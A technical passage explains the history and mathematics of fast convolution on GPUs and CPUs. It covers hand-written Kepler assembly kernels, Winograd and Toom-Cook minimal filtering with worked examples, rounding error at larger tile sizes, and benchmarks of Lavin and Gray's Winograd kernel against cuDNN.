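Together the changes made the kernel 2.6 times as fast, bringing it to 3.1 TFLOPS (88% of peak), compared with 2.7 TFLOPS (76%) for cuBLAS. The difference was larger for convolution, as it had been on Maxwell. Their direct kernel was 39% faster than cuDNN 4.0 on AlexNet, 46% faster on a version of VGG and 62% faster on OverFeat, averaged over the convolution layers. Nvidia had already replaced cuDNN 4.0 by the time the paper came out, so a comparison with a newer version would have been stronger.

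The K20m dates from 2012, so for more than four years it could have been running these networks about one and a half times as fast. Nvidia states that a Maxwell multiprocessor, with 128 cores, usually performs within 10% of a Kepler one with 192. Ordinary compiled programs had left many of Kepler's cores idle, a problem Nvidia solved by changing the hardware, and Zhang and colleagues recovered much of the same loss in software.

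### The cost of writing in assembly

These kernels don't carry over easily to other GPU generations. On Maxwell, every fourth register is in the same bank, but Kepler puts R0, R2, R8 and R10 together. Volta, which followed Pascal, has two wider banks instead of four. Gray's register numbers and instruction order therefore help much less on a newer chip. Zhang and colleagues' best Kepler kernel also uses 12×12 patches instead of 8×8, with up to 236 registers per thread. The general plan of blocks, patches and double buffering still works, but a programmer has to work out most of the details again.

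Nvidia doesn't document this level of its chips, so each new generation also requires more reverse engineering. Mistakes can be hard to find. If a programmer sets the wait after an arithmetic instruction too short, the chip reports no error, and the next instruction reads an old value.

Very few people could do this work. The contributor who had timed the integer routines called programmers with the skill and nerve for SASS "exceedingly rare, universally honored and respected, and completely insane", and thought that even top CUDA programmers should leave register banks to the compiler. That is sensible advice for most programs, but convolution was an exception because a handful of kernels took up most of the running time in a whole field's experiments. A few months of one specialist's work could therefore halve training time for thousands of users.

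Intel bought Nervana in 2016 and later ended all work on maxas, including bug fixes. The maxas code remains available under the MIT licence, and Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*, a reference list for developers of open-source graphics drivers, still includes it. eBay's maxDNN repository has been read-only since February 2022.

In 2017 Nvidia made part of this knowledge easier to use by releasing a preview of CUTLASS, a collection of C++ templates for writing matrix multiplication kernels. The templates include code that divides the work among blocks, warps and threads. ptxas still assigns the registers and schedules the instructions, but it has improved so much since 2014 that CUTLASS kernels can match cuBLAS without hand-written SASS.

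## Winograd's algorithm for 3×3 filters and its rounding error

Once direct kernels ran at over 90% of peak, a 3×3 layer could only get much faster on the same chip by doing less arithmetic. Fourier transforms save little on filters this small. Lavin and Gray found a better method in the 1980 book *Arithmetic Complexity of Computations*, where Shmuel Winograd worked out the minimum number of multiplications a filter needs. They used it to cut multiplications for 3×3 filters by a factor of 2.25 or 4, although the larger reduction brings a larger rounding error.

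### Two outputs from four multiplications

Engineers call a filter with r weights an r-tap filter, and F(m, r) is the task of computing m neighbouring outputs of such a filter. (The r in this notation is the width of the filter, not the arithmetic reduction.) Direct computation takes m × r multiplications. Winograd proved that the minimum is

$$m + r - 1$$

This is also the number of inputs that the m outputs depend on, so the best possible algorithm uses one multiplication per input. The count includes only multiplications of data by filter weights, not additions or multiplications by fixed constants.

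In F(2, 3), four inputs and three weights give two outputs:

$$y_0 = d_0g_0 + d_1g_1 + d_2g_2 \qquad y_1 = d_1g_0 + d_2g_1 + d_3g_2$$

Computed directly, they take six multiplications. Winograd's algorithm forms four products instead:

$$m_1 = g_0\,(d_0 - d_2) \qquad m_2 = \tfrac12\,(g_0 + g_1 + g_2)\,(d_1 + d_2)$$

$$m_3 = \tfrac12\,(g_0 - g_1 + g_2)\,(d_2 - d_1) \qquad m_4 = g_2\,(d_1 - d_3)$$

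The outputs are then

$$y_0 = m_1 + m_2 + m_3 \qquad y_1 = m_2 - m_3 - m_4$$

Expanding the two middle products shows why this works:

$$m_2 + m_3 = d_1g_1 + d_2(g_0 + g_2) \qquad m_2 - m_3 = d_1(g_0 + g_2) + d_2g_1$$

Adding m₁, which is d₀g₀ − d₂g₀, to the first expression cancels d₂g₀ and leaves y₀. Subtracting m₄, which is d₁g₂ − d₃g₂, from the second cancels d₁g₂ and leaves y₁.

With the inputs (1, 2, 3, 4) and the filter (1, 2, 3), the products are:

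| Product | Data factor | Filter factor | Value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| m₁ | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 | −2 |
| m₂ | 2 + 3 = 5 | (1 + 2 + 3) / 2 = 3 | 15 |
| m₃ | 3 − 2 = 1 | (1 − 2 + 3) / 2 = 1 | 1 |
| m₄ | 2 − 4 = −2 | 3 | −6 |

The outputs are −2 + 15 + 1 = 14 and 15 − 1 + 6 = 20. Direct computation gives the same results, 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and 2 + 6 + 12 = 20.

By itself, the algorithm is slower than direct computation on a GPU, where an addition occupies a core for as long as a multiply-add. It needs four additions for the data, five operations for the filter, four multiplications and four additions for the outputs, a total of 17 instructions, while direct computation needs six multiply-adds. As with Fourier transforms, the saving appears only when a layer shares the extra work among many channels and filters.

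### Where the products come from

The four products come from multiplying the polynomial g₀ + g₁x + g₂x², whose coefficients are the weights, by a polynomial with two coefficients. The result has four coefficients, so its values at four points determine it. Evaluating both polynomials at these points and multiplying the two values at each one therefore gives enough information to recover the coefficients.

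At x = 0 the filter polynomial equals g₀, at 1 it equals g₀ + g₁ + g₂, and at −1 it equals g₀ − g₁ + g₂. The fourth point is "infinity", which means taking the highest coefficient, g₂. Apart from the factor of ½, these are the filter factors in the table. Filtering runs the same calculation in the opposite direction, from four numbers to two. Transposing the matrices of the polynomial algorithm turns it into a filtering algorithm with the same number of multiplications.

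Andrei Toom and Stephen Cook developed this method in the 1960s. In *Error Analysis and Improving the Accuracy of Winograd Convolution*, Barabasz, Anderson and colleagues (2018) point out that Lavin and Gray generated their algorithms with it and not with Winograd's more general construction, but the name "Winograd convolution" is used for both. Lavin also published *wincnn*, a short Python program that derives the matrices for any F(m, r). The user chooses m + r − 2 finite points, and the program adds infinity as the last one. Any distinct points give a correct algorithm in exact arithmetic, but the choice strongly affects the rounding error.

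A Fourier transform is the same method, except that it evaluates the polynomials at complex numbers spaced evenly around the unit circle.

### From a row to an image

Three small matrices hold the coefficients of F(2, 3). B^T turns the inputs into the four data factors, G turns the weights into the four filter factors, and A^T turns the products into the outputs. The first row of B^T, for example, is (1, 0, −1, 0), which gives d₀ − d₂. The other two matrices are

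$$G = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad A^T = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0\\0&1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The algorithm still works if each d is a whole row of pixels and each g a whole row of weights. Each of the four products is then itself a one-dimensional filtering, of one row of pixels by one row of weights, and F(2, 3) can do that in four multiplications too. Nesting the algorithm in itself like this gives F(2×2, 3×3), which computes a 2×2 output tile from a 4×4 input tile:

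$$Y = A^T\left[(G\,g\,G^T) \odot (B^T d\,B)\right]A$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two 4×4 matrices entry by entry, which takes 16 multiplications. Direct convolution takes nine for each of the four outputs, or 36, which is 2.25 times as many.

Take the 4×4 image numbered 1 to 16 again, with a 3×3 filter whose weights are all 1. The transformed image and the transformed filter are:

$$B^T d\,B = \begin{pmatrix}0&-16&0&0\\-4&34&2&-4\\0&8&0&0\\0&-16&0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad G\,g\,G^T = \begin{pmatrix}1&1.5&0.5&1\\1.5&2.25&0.75&1.5\\0.5&0.75&0.25&0.5\\1&1.5&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

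Multiplying them entry by entry and applying the output transform gives

$$A^T\begin{pmatrix}0&-24&0&0\\-6&76.5&1.5&-6\\0&6&0&0\\0&-24&0&0\end{pmatrix}A = \begin{pmatrix}54&63\\90&99\end{pmatrix}$$

These are the sums of the nine pixels under each position of the filter. The top left sum, for example, is 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 9 + 10 + 11 = 54.

### Sixteen matrix multiplications

To process a whole layer, the program cuts each image channel into 4×4 tiles that overlap by two pixels, so the 2×2 outputs fit together without gaps. As in the Fourier programs, it transforms each tile and each filter channel only once and sums the products over all input channels before applying the output transform.

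The multiplication step becomes ordinary matrix multiplication. For the top left position of every tile, for instance, the transformed filters form a K × C matrix and the transformed tiles form a C × P matrix, where P is the number of tiles in the minibatch. Multiplying these matrices sums the products over the channels. The program does this for each of the 16 positions, so the layer becomes 16 GEMMs.

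These matrices are large even for a single image. In a VGG layer with 56×56 outputs, F(2×2, 3×3) produces 784 tiles per image, which gives each GEMM 784 columns. The 2013 Fourier program treated each image as one tile, so its matrices had only as many rows as there were images in the minibatch.

Lavin and Gray count 32 additions for transforming one data tile, 28 instructions for one filter channel and 24 additions for one output tile. With a single tile, channel and filter, the algorithm would therefore take 100 instructions in place of 36. With C channels, K filters and P tiles, the average for each combination of a tile, a channel and a filter is

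$$16 + \frac{32}{K} + \frac{28}{P} + \frac{24}{C}$$

For a single image in the layer with 56×56 outputs, 256 channels and 256 filters, this comes to 16.3. The transforms add less than 2%.

With this much sharing, even inefficient transforms add little work. In *Deep Tensor Convolution on Multicores*, Budden, Matveev and colleagues (2016) counted the multiplications for one-dimensional F(2, 3) with M channels and M filters. They assumed that the filters were transformed in advance and computed the other two transforms as plain matrix multiplications, counting multiplications by zero, for a total of 4M² + 24M. Direct convolution needs 6M², so the fast algorithm breaks even at 12 channels. At 256 channels it reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of 1.47, close to the maximum of 1.5.

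### A larger tile: F(4×4, 3×3)

A larger tile needs fewer multiplications per output because neighbouring tiles overlap by two pixels whatever their size. F(4, 3) computes four outputs from six inputs with six multiplications instead of twelve. It uses the points 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and infinity, which lead to these products:

| Product | Data factor | Filter factor |
|---|---:|---:|
| m₁ | 4d₀ − 5d₂ + d₄ | g₀ / 4 |
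| m₂ | −4d₁ − 4d₂ + d₃ + d₄ | −(g₀ + g₁ + g₂) / 6 |
| m₃ | 4d₁ − 4d₂ − d₃ + d₄ | −(g₀ − g₁ + g₂) / 6 |
| m₄ | −2d₁ − d₂ + 2d₃ + d₄ | (g₀ + 2g₁ + 4g₂) / 24 |
| m₅ | 2d₁ − d₂ − 2d₃ + d₄ | (g₀ − 2g₁ + 4g₂) / 24 |
| m₆ | 4d₁ − 5d₃ + d₅ | g₂ |

The four rows of A^T combine the products into the outputs:

$$y_0 = m_1 + m_2 + m_3 + m_4 + m_5 \qquad y_1 = m_2 - m_3 + 2m_4 - 2m_5$$

$$y_2 = m_2 + m_3 + 4m_4 + 4m_5 \qquad y_3 = m_2 - m_3 + 8m_4 - 8m_5 + m_6$$

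For the inputs (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6) and the filter (1, 2, 3), the six products are −1.5, 11, 1, 4.25, −0.75 and −18. The last row of A^T combines them into 11 − 1 + 8 × 4.25 + 8 × 0.75 − 18 = 32, which matches the fourth output computed directly, 4×1 + 5×2 + 6×3.

Nested in itself, the algorithm becomes F(4×4, 3×3). It takes 36 multiplications for 16 outputs, and direct convolution takes 144, so the reduction is 4. The transforms are heavier, with 156 instructions for a data tile, 72 for a filter channel and 100 for an output tile. From Lavin and Gray's instruction counts, the reductions for a forward pass of three VGG layers over a single image work out as follows:

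| Channels | Filters | Output | F(2×2, 3×3) | F(4×4, 3×3) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 64 | 224×224 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 256 | 256 | 56×56 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 512 | 512 | 14×14 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The first layer has only three channels over which to spread the work of each output transform. In the last layer, 4×4 tiles don't fit evenly into the 14×14 output, so the program computes a 16×16 output and discards the excess. A single image also has only 16 tiles in that layer over which to spread the work of the filter transforms.

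### The backward passes and other kinds of layer

The data-gradient pass also uses 3×3 filters, so the same algorithms work. In the weight-gradient pass, the errors act as an image-sized filter, and Winograd's transforms for a filter that large would require far too much computation.

Lavin and Gray cut the errors into 2×2 blocks and treat each block as a small filter. Together with the 4×4 input tile beneath it, each block contributes one 3×3 output, and the sum of these over all blocks is the gradient. This calls for F(3×3, 2×2), in which the sizes of the filter and the output have changed places. In one dimension, its four products are

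$$(d_0 - d_2)\,g_0 \qquad (d_1 + d_2)\,\frac{g_0 + g_1}{2} \qquad (d_2 - d_1)\,\frac{g_0 - g_1}{2} \qquad (d_3 - d_1)\,g_1$$

The points are again 0, 1, −1 and infinity, so the data factors are the same as in F(2, 3) except for the sign of the last one. In two dimensions the algorithm takes 16 multiplications instead of direct convolution's 36, so all three training passes can have the same 2.25-fold reduction. In the weight-gradient pass, the matrix products sum over tiles instead of channels, and each filter-channel pair needs only one output transform.

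Lavin and Gray's algorithms require a stride of 1. *Fast Convolution Based on Winograd Minimum Filtering* (Tong and Huang, 2021) lists several later extensions that split strided or larger filters into small ones with a stride of 1.

Winograd's algorithm is also poorly suited to filters with many zero weights, because its transform replaces zeros with nonzero values. When 90% of the weights are zero, direct convolution that skips zero weights needs on average 0.9 multiplications per output for each channel and filter, compared with 4 for F(2×2, 3×3). *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Sparse Convolution* (2026) still treats Winograd convolution as the standard fast method for small filters, but estimates that at this level of sparsity direct convolution could be 4.5 to 4.8 times as fast on an Nvidia A100. The estimate assumes that a program can handle the irregular memory access that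 sparse filters cause.

### Multiplication counts compared with Fourier transforms

Fourier convolution can also use overlapping tiles, and like Winograd's method it multiplies transformed tiles entry by entry. Its entries are complex numbers, however, and the usual way of multiplying two complex numbers takes four real multiplications. Because the transforms of real inputs are symmetric, almost half of the entries can be skipped, which leaves slightly more than two real multiplications per input, while Winograd's algorithms always need exactly one.

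A trick that goes back to Gauss multiplies complex numbers with three real multiplications and some extra additions, bringing the Fourier method down to just over 1.5 per input. Lavin and Gray knew of no convolutional network software that used it. These are their counts for 3×3 filters:

| Method | Input tile | Multiplications per output |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct | 3×3 | 9.00 |
| F(2×2, 3×3) | 4×4 | 4.00 |
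| F(4×4, 3×3) | 6×6 | 2.25 |
| FFT | 16×16 | 2.94 |
| FFT | 64×64 | 2.20 |
| FFT, three-multiplication products | 16×16 | 2.20 |

To match Winograd's 6×6 tile, a Fourier program needs a 64×64 tile, or a 16×16 tile with the three-multiplication trick. With the 64×64 tile, transforming the data takes about twice as many instructions per output, and the nine filter weights become about 4,096 numbers, compared with 36 for F(4×4, 3×3). The large tile also wastes work unless the image width is close to a multiple of 62, and each image has so few tiles that the matrix products are small.

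The 16×16 tile avoids most of this, and Lavin and Gray considered it a serious competitor to Winograd's algorithm. But it needs a much larger workspace, which is a drawback on a GPU with little on-chip memory.

### Why larger tiles lose accuracy

F(6×6, 3×3) would need only 1.78 multiplications per output. Lavin and Gray did not use it in their main tests, partly because its transforms require more computation and partly because of rounding error.

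The matrices of F(2, 3) contain only 0, ±1 and ±½, and multiplying by these numbers causes no rounding error in binary arithmetic. The matrices of F(4, 3) also contain sixths and twenty-fourths, which a computer can't store exactly. The last row of A^T multiplies two of the products by 8, which also multiplies their rounding errors by 8, or by up to 64 in two dimensions, where the program applies the matrix twice. The 8 is the cube of 2, one of the interpolation points. With six outputs, the highest power is 2⁵ = 32.

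Lavin and Gray measured the largest error in any output on VGG layers with random data, using a double-precision calculation as the reference. In units of 10⁻⁵, they found:

| Channels | Output | Direct | F(2×2, 3×3) | F(4×4, 3×3) | All three, fp16 data |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 | 224×224 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 28 | 1,140 |
| 256 | 56×56 | 15 | 5.3 | 91 | 1,990 |
| 512 | 14×14 | 34 | 4.2 | 108 | 2,610 |

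F(2×2, 3×3) is more accurate than direct convolution because its transforms lose very little precision and its multiplication step sums C products per result instead of 9C, which leaves fewer chances to round. F(4×4, 3×3) has three to seven times the error of direct convolution. When Lavin and Gray stored the data in fp16 but did all the arithmetic in fp32, all three methods were equally accurate, because rounding the inputs caused much more error than the algorithms did. Other groups had already trained networks on fp16 data, so Lavin and Gray concluded that F(4×4, 3×3) was accurate enough.

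Barabasz and colleagues proved that the worst-case error grows at least exponentially with the size of the tile, and that the bound in two dimensions is roughly the square of the one-dimensional bound. They also measured average errors in fp32, after searching over 40,000 sets of points for good ones:

| Output tile | Multiplications per output | Error relative to direct convolution |
|---:|---:|---:|
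| 2×2 | 4.00 | 1.7 |
| 4×4 | 2.25 | 7.1 |
| 6×6 | 1.78 | 19 |
| 8×8 | 1.56 | 160 |
| 16×16 | 1.27 | 420,000 |

In this test, F(2×2, 3×3) has a slightly larger error than direct convolution, probably because the test used a single channel, so there were no long sums to shorten. Increasing the output tile from 4×4 to 8×8 cuts the multiplications by another 31% but makes the error 22 times as large.

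Improving the numerical methods reduces the error by a smaller amount. Barabasz and colleagues reduced it by about 12% in two dimensions by choosing the order of the additions. Computing the transforms in double precision typically reduced it by about a third in their work. *Winograd Convolution for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) searched for points of the form ±c and ±1/c and reduced the error by 28%.

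### Fewer bits

Rounding error is a much worse problem when a program also computes in low precision. Lohia (2025), in *NOVA*, ran image-recognition networks with Winograd transforms rounded to fp16. ResNet-18 classified 78.3% of 640 test images correctly with F(4×4, 3×3), but 11.3% with F(6×6, 3×3).

Lohia attributes the collapse to the condition number of the matrix behind the transforms, which measures how much the transforms can magnify a relative error. With whole-number points, the condition number is 3.2 for F(2, 3), 42.5 for F(4, 3) and 2,075 for F(6, 3), and these values are squared in two dimensions. A search for better fractional points found 0, ±3/5, ±1 and ±7/6, which lower the condition number for F(6, 3) to 77. With these points, accuracy rose back to 76.9% without retraining or extra arithmetic.

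Lohia's comparison probably makes the usual algorithm look worse than it is, because its baseline uses the points ±3. But *Data-Free Group-Wise Fully Quantized Winograd Convolution via Learnable Scales* (Pan, Tuzi and colleagues, 2024) lists ±½ as the widely used choice for F(6, 3), and Barabasz and colleagues' search also selected ±½.

Pan and colleagues, at the chip designer Arm, worked with 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. A group of these numbers has to share one scale. After the Winograd transforms, the typical size of the numbers varies greatly across positions in the tile, so a scale that fits the largest ones rounds the small ones to zero.

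Their remedy is to multiply each row of the data and filter transforms by an adjustable factor and to undo both factors in the output transform. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, but it can even out the sizes. They tuned the factors on random noise, without any training images. For ResNet-18, which reaches 69.76% on ImageNet in full precision, the results were:

| Algorithm | Standard transforms, 8 bits | Tuned factors, 8 bits |
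|---|---:|---:|
| F(4×4, 3×3) | 4.26% | 69.44% |
| F(6×6, 3×3) | 0.08% | 68.51% |

In an image generator running on an Arm server CPU, the 8-bit Winograd kernels improved the run time of the convolution layers by 31.3% over optimised 8-bit direct kernels, and that of the whole program by 12.8%, both far below a factor of 4.

Apple builds F(4×4, 3×3) into the Neural Engine, the part of its chips that runs neural networks. According to *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), the compiler sets a higher minimum workload for using the algorithm on floating-point convolutions, because of the loss of precision. Above that minimum, it uses the algorithm only if a cost model predicts that it will outperform direct convolution.

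Winograd's algorithms are also used in private inference, where two parties run a network together without revealing their data to each other. Multiplying private numbers is resource-intensive, while the transform matrices are public constants. *UFO* (2026) therefore combines Winograd convolution with low-precision numbers, accepting many more additions in exchange for fewer multiplications.

### The case for Fourier transforms on CPUs

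Because of rounding error, the major libraries limited Winograd's algorithms to 6×6 input tiles. Fourier transforms have no such limit. Their interpolation points all lie on the unit circle, so the powers of these points never grow. Zlateski, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *FFT Convolutions are Faster than Winograd on Modern CPUs, Here's Why*, measured an average error of 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ for Winograd with 6×6 tiles and 1.2 × 10⁻³ with 8×8 tiles. Direct convolution had an error of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, and the Fourier method stayed below 3 × 10⁻⁷ at every tile size. (The jump from 6×6 to 8×8 tiles is far larger than in Barabasz and colleagues' tests, perhaps because of a different choice of points.)

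Zlateski and colleagues argued that programmers had optimised Winograd convolution much more carefully than Fourier convolution. They took a highly tuned Winograd program for CPUs, replaced its transforms with Fourier transforms and kept about 90% of the code. They timed the forward passes of AlexNet and VGG on ten systems. On an Intel Xeon Gold, the Fourier versions were faster on six of the twelve layers, Winograd was faster on three, and their speeds were about equal on the other three. AlexNet's convolution layers took 32 milliseconds with the ordinary Fourier version and 59 with Winograd.

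For 3×3 filters, the Fourier method's advantage over Winograd comes from lower memory traffic, not fewer multiplications. In VGG's second layer, the best Fourier tile was 27×27, which needs about 2.4 real multiplications per output, slightly more than Winograd's 2.25. But Winograd's 6×6 tile yields 16 outputs, so the program writes and reads back 2.25 transformed numbers per output pixel in every channel, compared with 1.2 for the 27×27 Fourier tile.

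The transforms do very little arithmetic on each number, and Winograd's perform at most 2.4 FLOPs for every byte they move. The CPUs in the test could perform between 11 and 41 FLOPs in the time it takes to move one byte, so memory bandwidth alone determines how long the transforms take. The multiplication step also favours the Fourier method, because its complex products involve about twice as much arithmetic per byte. A model based on these quantities predicted the relative speed of the two methods with a typical error of 8% to 10%.

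AlexNet's second layer is different because its 5×5 filters also give the Fourier method a large advantage in arithmetic. With these filters, a 6×6 Winograd tile yields only 2×2 outputs, at nine multiplications per output. The best Fourier tile was 31×31, which covers the layer's whole 27×27 output at about 2.7 multiplications per output. Part of the near-twofold speedup on AlexNet therefore comes from doing less arithmetic.

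Zlateski and colleagues tested only CPUs but expected their analysis to apply to GPUs. In another paper, *A Deeper Look at FFT and Winograd Convolutions*, they put Nvidia's Titan Xp at 20 FLOPs per byte, well within the range of the CPUs. But their programs write the results of each stage to main memory before starting the next. A kernel that keeps the transformed tiles on the chip avoids most of this traffic. Lavin and Gray were able to write one for Maxwell GPUs because F(2×2, 3×3) uses small 4×4 tiles.

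## Lavin and Gray's Winograd kernel on the Titan X

In November 2015 Lavin and Gray added a GPU kernel to their paper. It runs F(2×2, 3×3), the Winograd algorithm with 4×4 input tiles, on Maxwell chips. The Fourier programs had cut the arithmetic of some layers by a factor of 14 or 25, but ran at only about 10% of peak. The Winograd kernel cuts the arithmetic by at most a factor of 2.25, but runs at around 60% of peak. On the convolution layers of VGG it reached up to 9.49 effective TFLOPS with fp32 data and 10.28 with fp16 data, on a card with a peak of 6.9 TFLOPS.

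### Keeping the transformed tiles on the chip

The simplest way to run the algorithm uses separate programs for the transforms and the 16 matrix multiplications. Each program writes its results to main memory, and the next one reads them back.

In an earlier version of their paper, Lavin and Gray tested this approach on a CPU, using Intel's matrix multiplication routine. This implementation ran VGG's convolution layers 2.6 times as fast as Caffe, but the transforms took a quarter of the running time because of their heavy memory traffic.

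The same thing would have happened on the Titan X. In the VGG layer with 56×56 outputs, 256 channels and 256 filters, the transformed tiles of one image take up 12.8 MB, four times as much as the image itself, and the products take up another 12.8 MB. Writing both to memory and reading them back would take 0.15 milliseconds at the card's bandwidth of 336 GB per second, while the multiplications take 0.24 milliseconds at peak speed.

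Lavin and Gray therefore fused all the steps into one kernel. It divides the layer among thread blocks, groups of threads that run on the same multiprocessor and share its on-chip memory. Each thread block handles 32 tiles and 32 filters:

1. The threads load the tiles and filters for a few channels at a time.
2. They transform both and put the results in shared memory.
3. For each of the 16 positions in a tile, they multiply the 32 filter values by the 32 tile values and add the products to a 32×32 matrix of running totals. Then they move on to the next channels.
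4. After the last channel, they transform the totals and write only the finished 2×2 outputs to main memory.

Fusing the steps saves memory traffic but repeats some arithmetic. With 256 filters, eight thread blocks work on the same 32 tiles, and each of them transforms the tiles again. The work of each data transform is shared among only 32 filters, and that of each filter transform among only 32 tiles. In the layer above, the average for each combination of a tile, a channel and a filter rises from 16.3 instructions to

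$$16 + \frac{32}{32} + \frac{28}{32} + \frac{24}{256} \approx 18.0$$

Direct convolution takes 36, so the reduction falls from 2.2 to 2.0.

### Registers, caches and the filter transform

Gray's matrix multiplication used blocks of 64×64 results. The Winograd kernel has to keep 16 matrices on the chip at once, so its blocks are only 32×32, which still requires 16,384 running totals.

*Optimizing Batched Winograd Convolution on GPUs* (Yan, Wang and Chu, 2020) lists the resources used by a later cuDNN kernel with the same block size. Each block has 256 threads, so each thread holds 64 totals, as in Gray's SGEMM. Including inputs and addresses, each thread needs 126 registers, and each block needs 48 KB of shared memory. A Maxwell multiprocessor has 65,536 registers and 96 KB of shared memory, enough for exactly two blocks. Lavin and Gray also fitted two blocks on each multiprocessor, so that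 one could compute while the other waited for data.

The smaller blocks reuse each number less, doing 16 multiply-adds per transformed number compared with 32 per number in Gray's SGEMM. The Winograd kernel therefore does 8 FLOPs per byte, while the Titan X can perform about 21 FLOPs in the time it takes to load one byte from main memory. If every number came from main memory, the kernel could not exceed 39% of peak.

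Most of the numbers therefore have to come from the GPU's caches. Lavin and Gray ordered the thread blocks so that the GPU applies a group of up to 128 filters to each set of tiles before moving to the next set. Each group's filters stay in the level-2 cache, which all multiprocessors share. With 512 filters, the GPU has to load each tile from main memory only four times. This order cut memory traffic by almost half.

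The kernel's main loop was also too long for the instruction cache, which holds about 720 instructions, so the GPU had to fetch part of the loop again on every pass. Lavin and Gray reduced the delay by starting the loop at the beginning of a cache line, but could not eliminate it.

The kernel chooses tiles differently for small minibatches. Like cuda-convnet, it stores the same pixel of all images side by side. With 32 or more images, a thread block takes one tile from each of 32 images. With fewer, it takes several neighbouring tiles from each image, up to a patch of 8×4 tiles when there is only one image. Because neighbouring tiles overlap by two pixels, many loads hit the cache.

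In a second version of the kernel, called FX, a separate program transforms the filters first and stores them in main memory. This avoids repeating the filter transforms and lowers the instruction count above to 17.1. The workspace holds 16 numbers for each filter-channel pair, or 16 MB for 512 filters and 512 channels. cuDNN's Fourier method used up to 2.6 GB in the same tests.

FX was usually the faster version, except in layers with very many filters and channels. According to Lavin and Gray, memory bandwidth limits the filter transform, so a larger set of filters lowers the efficiency. The cache may also play a part, because a group of 128 filters with 512 channels takes up 2.4 MB before the transform, which fits in the Titan X's 3 MB level-2 cache, and 4.2 MB after it, which does not.

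### VGG against cuDNN v3

Lavin and Gray timed the forward pass of all 16 convolution layers in the 19-layer VGG, which Simonyan and Zisserman call network E. The baseline was the third release of cuDNN. They used a factory-overclocked Titan X and switched off its boost clock. These are the results in fp32:

| Images | cuDNN v3 (ms) | Winograd (ms) | cuDNN v3 (effective TFLOPS) | Winograd (effective TFLOPS) | Speedup |
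|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 3.12 | 7.03 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 9.9 | 3.83 | 7.89 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 104.7 | 17.7 | 1.49 | 8.81 | 5.91 |
| 8 | 241.2 | 33.1 | 1.29 | 9.43 | 7.28 |
| 16 | 203.1 | 65.8 | 3.07 | 9.49 | 3.09 |
| 32 | 237.1 | 132.4 | 5.27 | 9.43 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 394.1 | 266.5 | 6.34 | 9.37 | 1.48 |

Lavin and Gray give the card's peak as 6.96 TFLOPS, slightly above the 6.92 calculated from the 3,072 cores and 1,126 MHz clock speed they state. A kernel that reached this peak and cut multiplications by the full factor of 2.25 would run at 15.7 effective TFLOPS. With 64 images, the Winograd kernel reached 9.37, or 60% of that.

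The arithmetic of the transforms accounts for some of the missing 40%. With the count of 17.1 instructions for FX, r is about 2.1 and e about 64%. Storing the data in fp16 raised the speed with 64 images by 10%, to 10.28 TFLOPS, although the cores did the same arithmetic, so memory traffic accounts for another part.

Nervana's direct kernels had reached 86% of peak on VGG's forward pass. Winograd's algorithm lowered e by about a quarter but more than doubled r, so the Winograd kernel was about 1.6 times as fast as Nervana's. It was also 1.35 times as fast as a direct kernel running at the card's peak would have been.

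With a single image, the Winograd kernel ran at three quarters of its best speed, and cuDNN ran at about half of its own. Speed on single images matters for pedestrian detection in self-driving cars, an example from Lavin and Gray's abstract, because a car can't wait for a full minibatch before processing an image.

The kernel was slowest on layers with 14×14 outputs at a batch size of one, but it still ran at over 5 TFLOPS, compared with 1.6 for cuDNN. Each 14×14 output has 49 tiles, which the kernel processes in two patches of 32, so 15 of the 64 tile positions produce unwanted outputs. With 512 filters, there are also only 32 thread blocks for the card's 24 multiprocessors, which have room for 48.

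### The speedup of 7.28

The two largest speedups in the table come mostly from a fault in cuDNN. Its run time rose fivefold between two and four images, and eight images took longer than sixteen. Lavin and Gray found that cuDNN had switched to its Fourier method for these minibatches, even though it ran at less than 2 TFLOPS on them. They thought this was "probably just a bug".

Lavin and Gray suspected that cuDNN's Fourier method used large tiles, or even a single tile per image, which makes the matrix products too small unless the minibatch is large.

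A user could have avoided the problem by feeding cuDNN two images at a time. Eight images would then have taken about 81 milliseconds instead of 241, and the Winograd kernel would have been 2.5 times as fast as cuDNN. For four images, it would have been 2.3 times as fast.

*Accelerating CNN inference on FPGAs* (Abdelouahab, Pelcat and colleagues, 2018), a survey of neural networks on reconfigurable chips, cites 7.28 as the maximum speedup over "classical GEMM based" convolution on the 16-layer VGG. The test actually used the 19-layer version, and the slow baseline was a Fourier method.

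A gain of that size over GEMM would be hard to explain, because Winograd's algorithm saves a factor of 2.25 at most. The GEMM kernel would have to be less than a third as efficient as the Winograd kernel, but cuDNN ran at 55% of peak with two images, before the switch to Fourier transforms.

Yan and colleagues later used newer hardware to make the comparison that the survey describes. They timed the Winograd and GEMM-based methods of cuDNN 7.6.1 on the 3×3 layers of ResNet, using a V100, a Volta-generation data-centre card. Winograd was on average 1.4 times as fast as the GEMM-based methods, with a range from 0.81 to 1.67.

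### Nervana's release in neon

Nervana Systems added Winograd kernels to neon, its open-source deep learning framework, on 4 March 2016, according to the company's *Releases*. They came with autotuning routines and benchmarking scripts, and by the end of April neon included an object detector that used the kernels. Leishman, apark263 and colleagues noted in *neon* (2016) that work on the convolution kernels continued that summer. A July release added support for Pascal cards.

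Nervana announced that the kernel ran at two to three times the speed of cuDNN v4, depending on the network. It tested VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet on a Titan X with the clock fixed at 1 GHz, so that changes in clock speed would not affect the comparison. MaryT_Intel reposted the announcement on Intel's community site as *Not so fast, FFT*.

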